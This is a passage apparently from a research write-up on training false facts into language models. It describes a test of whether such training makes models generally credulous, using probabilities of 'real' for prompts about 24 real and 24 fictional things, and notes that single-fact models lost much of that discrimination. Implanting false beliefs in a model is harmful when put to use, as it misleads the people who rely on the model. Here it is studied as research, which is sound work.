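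They also used token probabilities to test whether training had made the models more credulous in general. They had each model complete "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and similar sentences about 24 real and 24 fictional things, and averaged the probability of "real" over three wordings and three system prompts. The single model kept most of the original model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, but the models trained on one fact each lost much of it.

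This complicates the comparison, because those models also defended their implanted facts best. Some of their apparent conviction may come from a general readiness to accept false things as real. Running the same push-back test on a false claim that nobody had implanted would show how much of it does.
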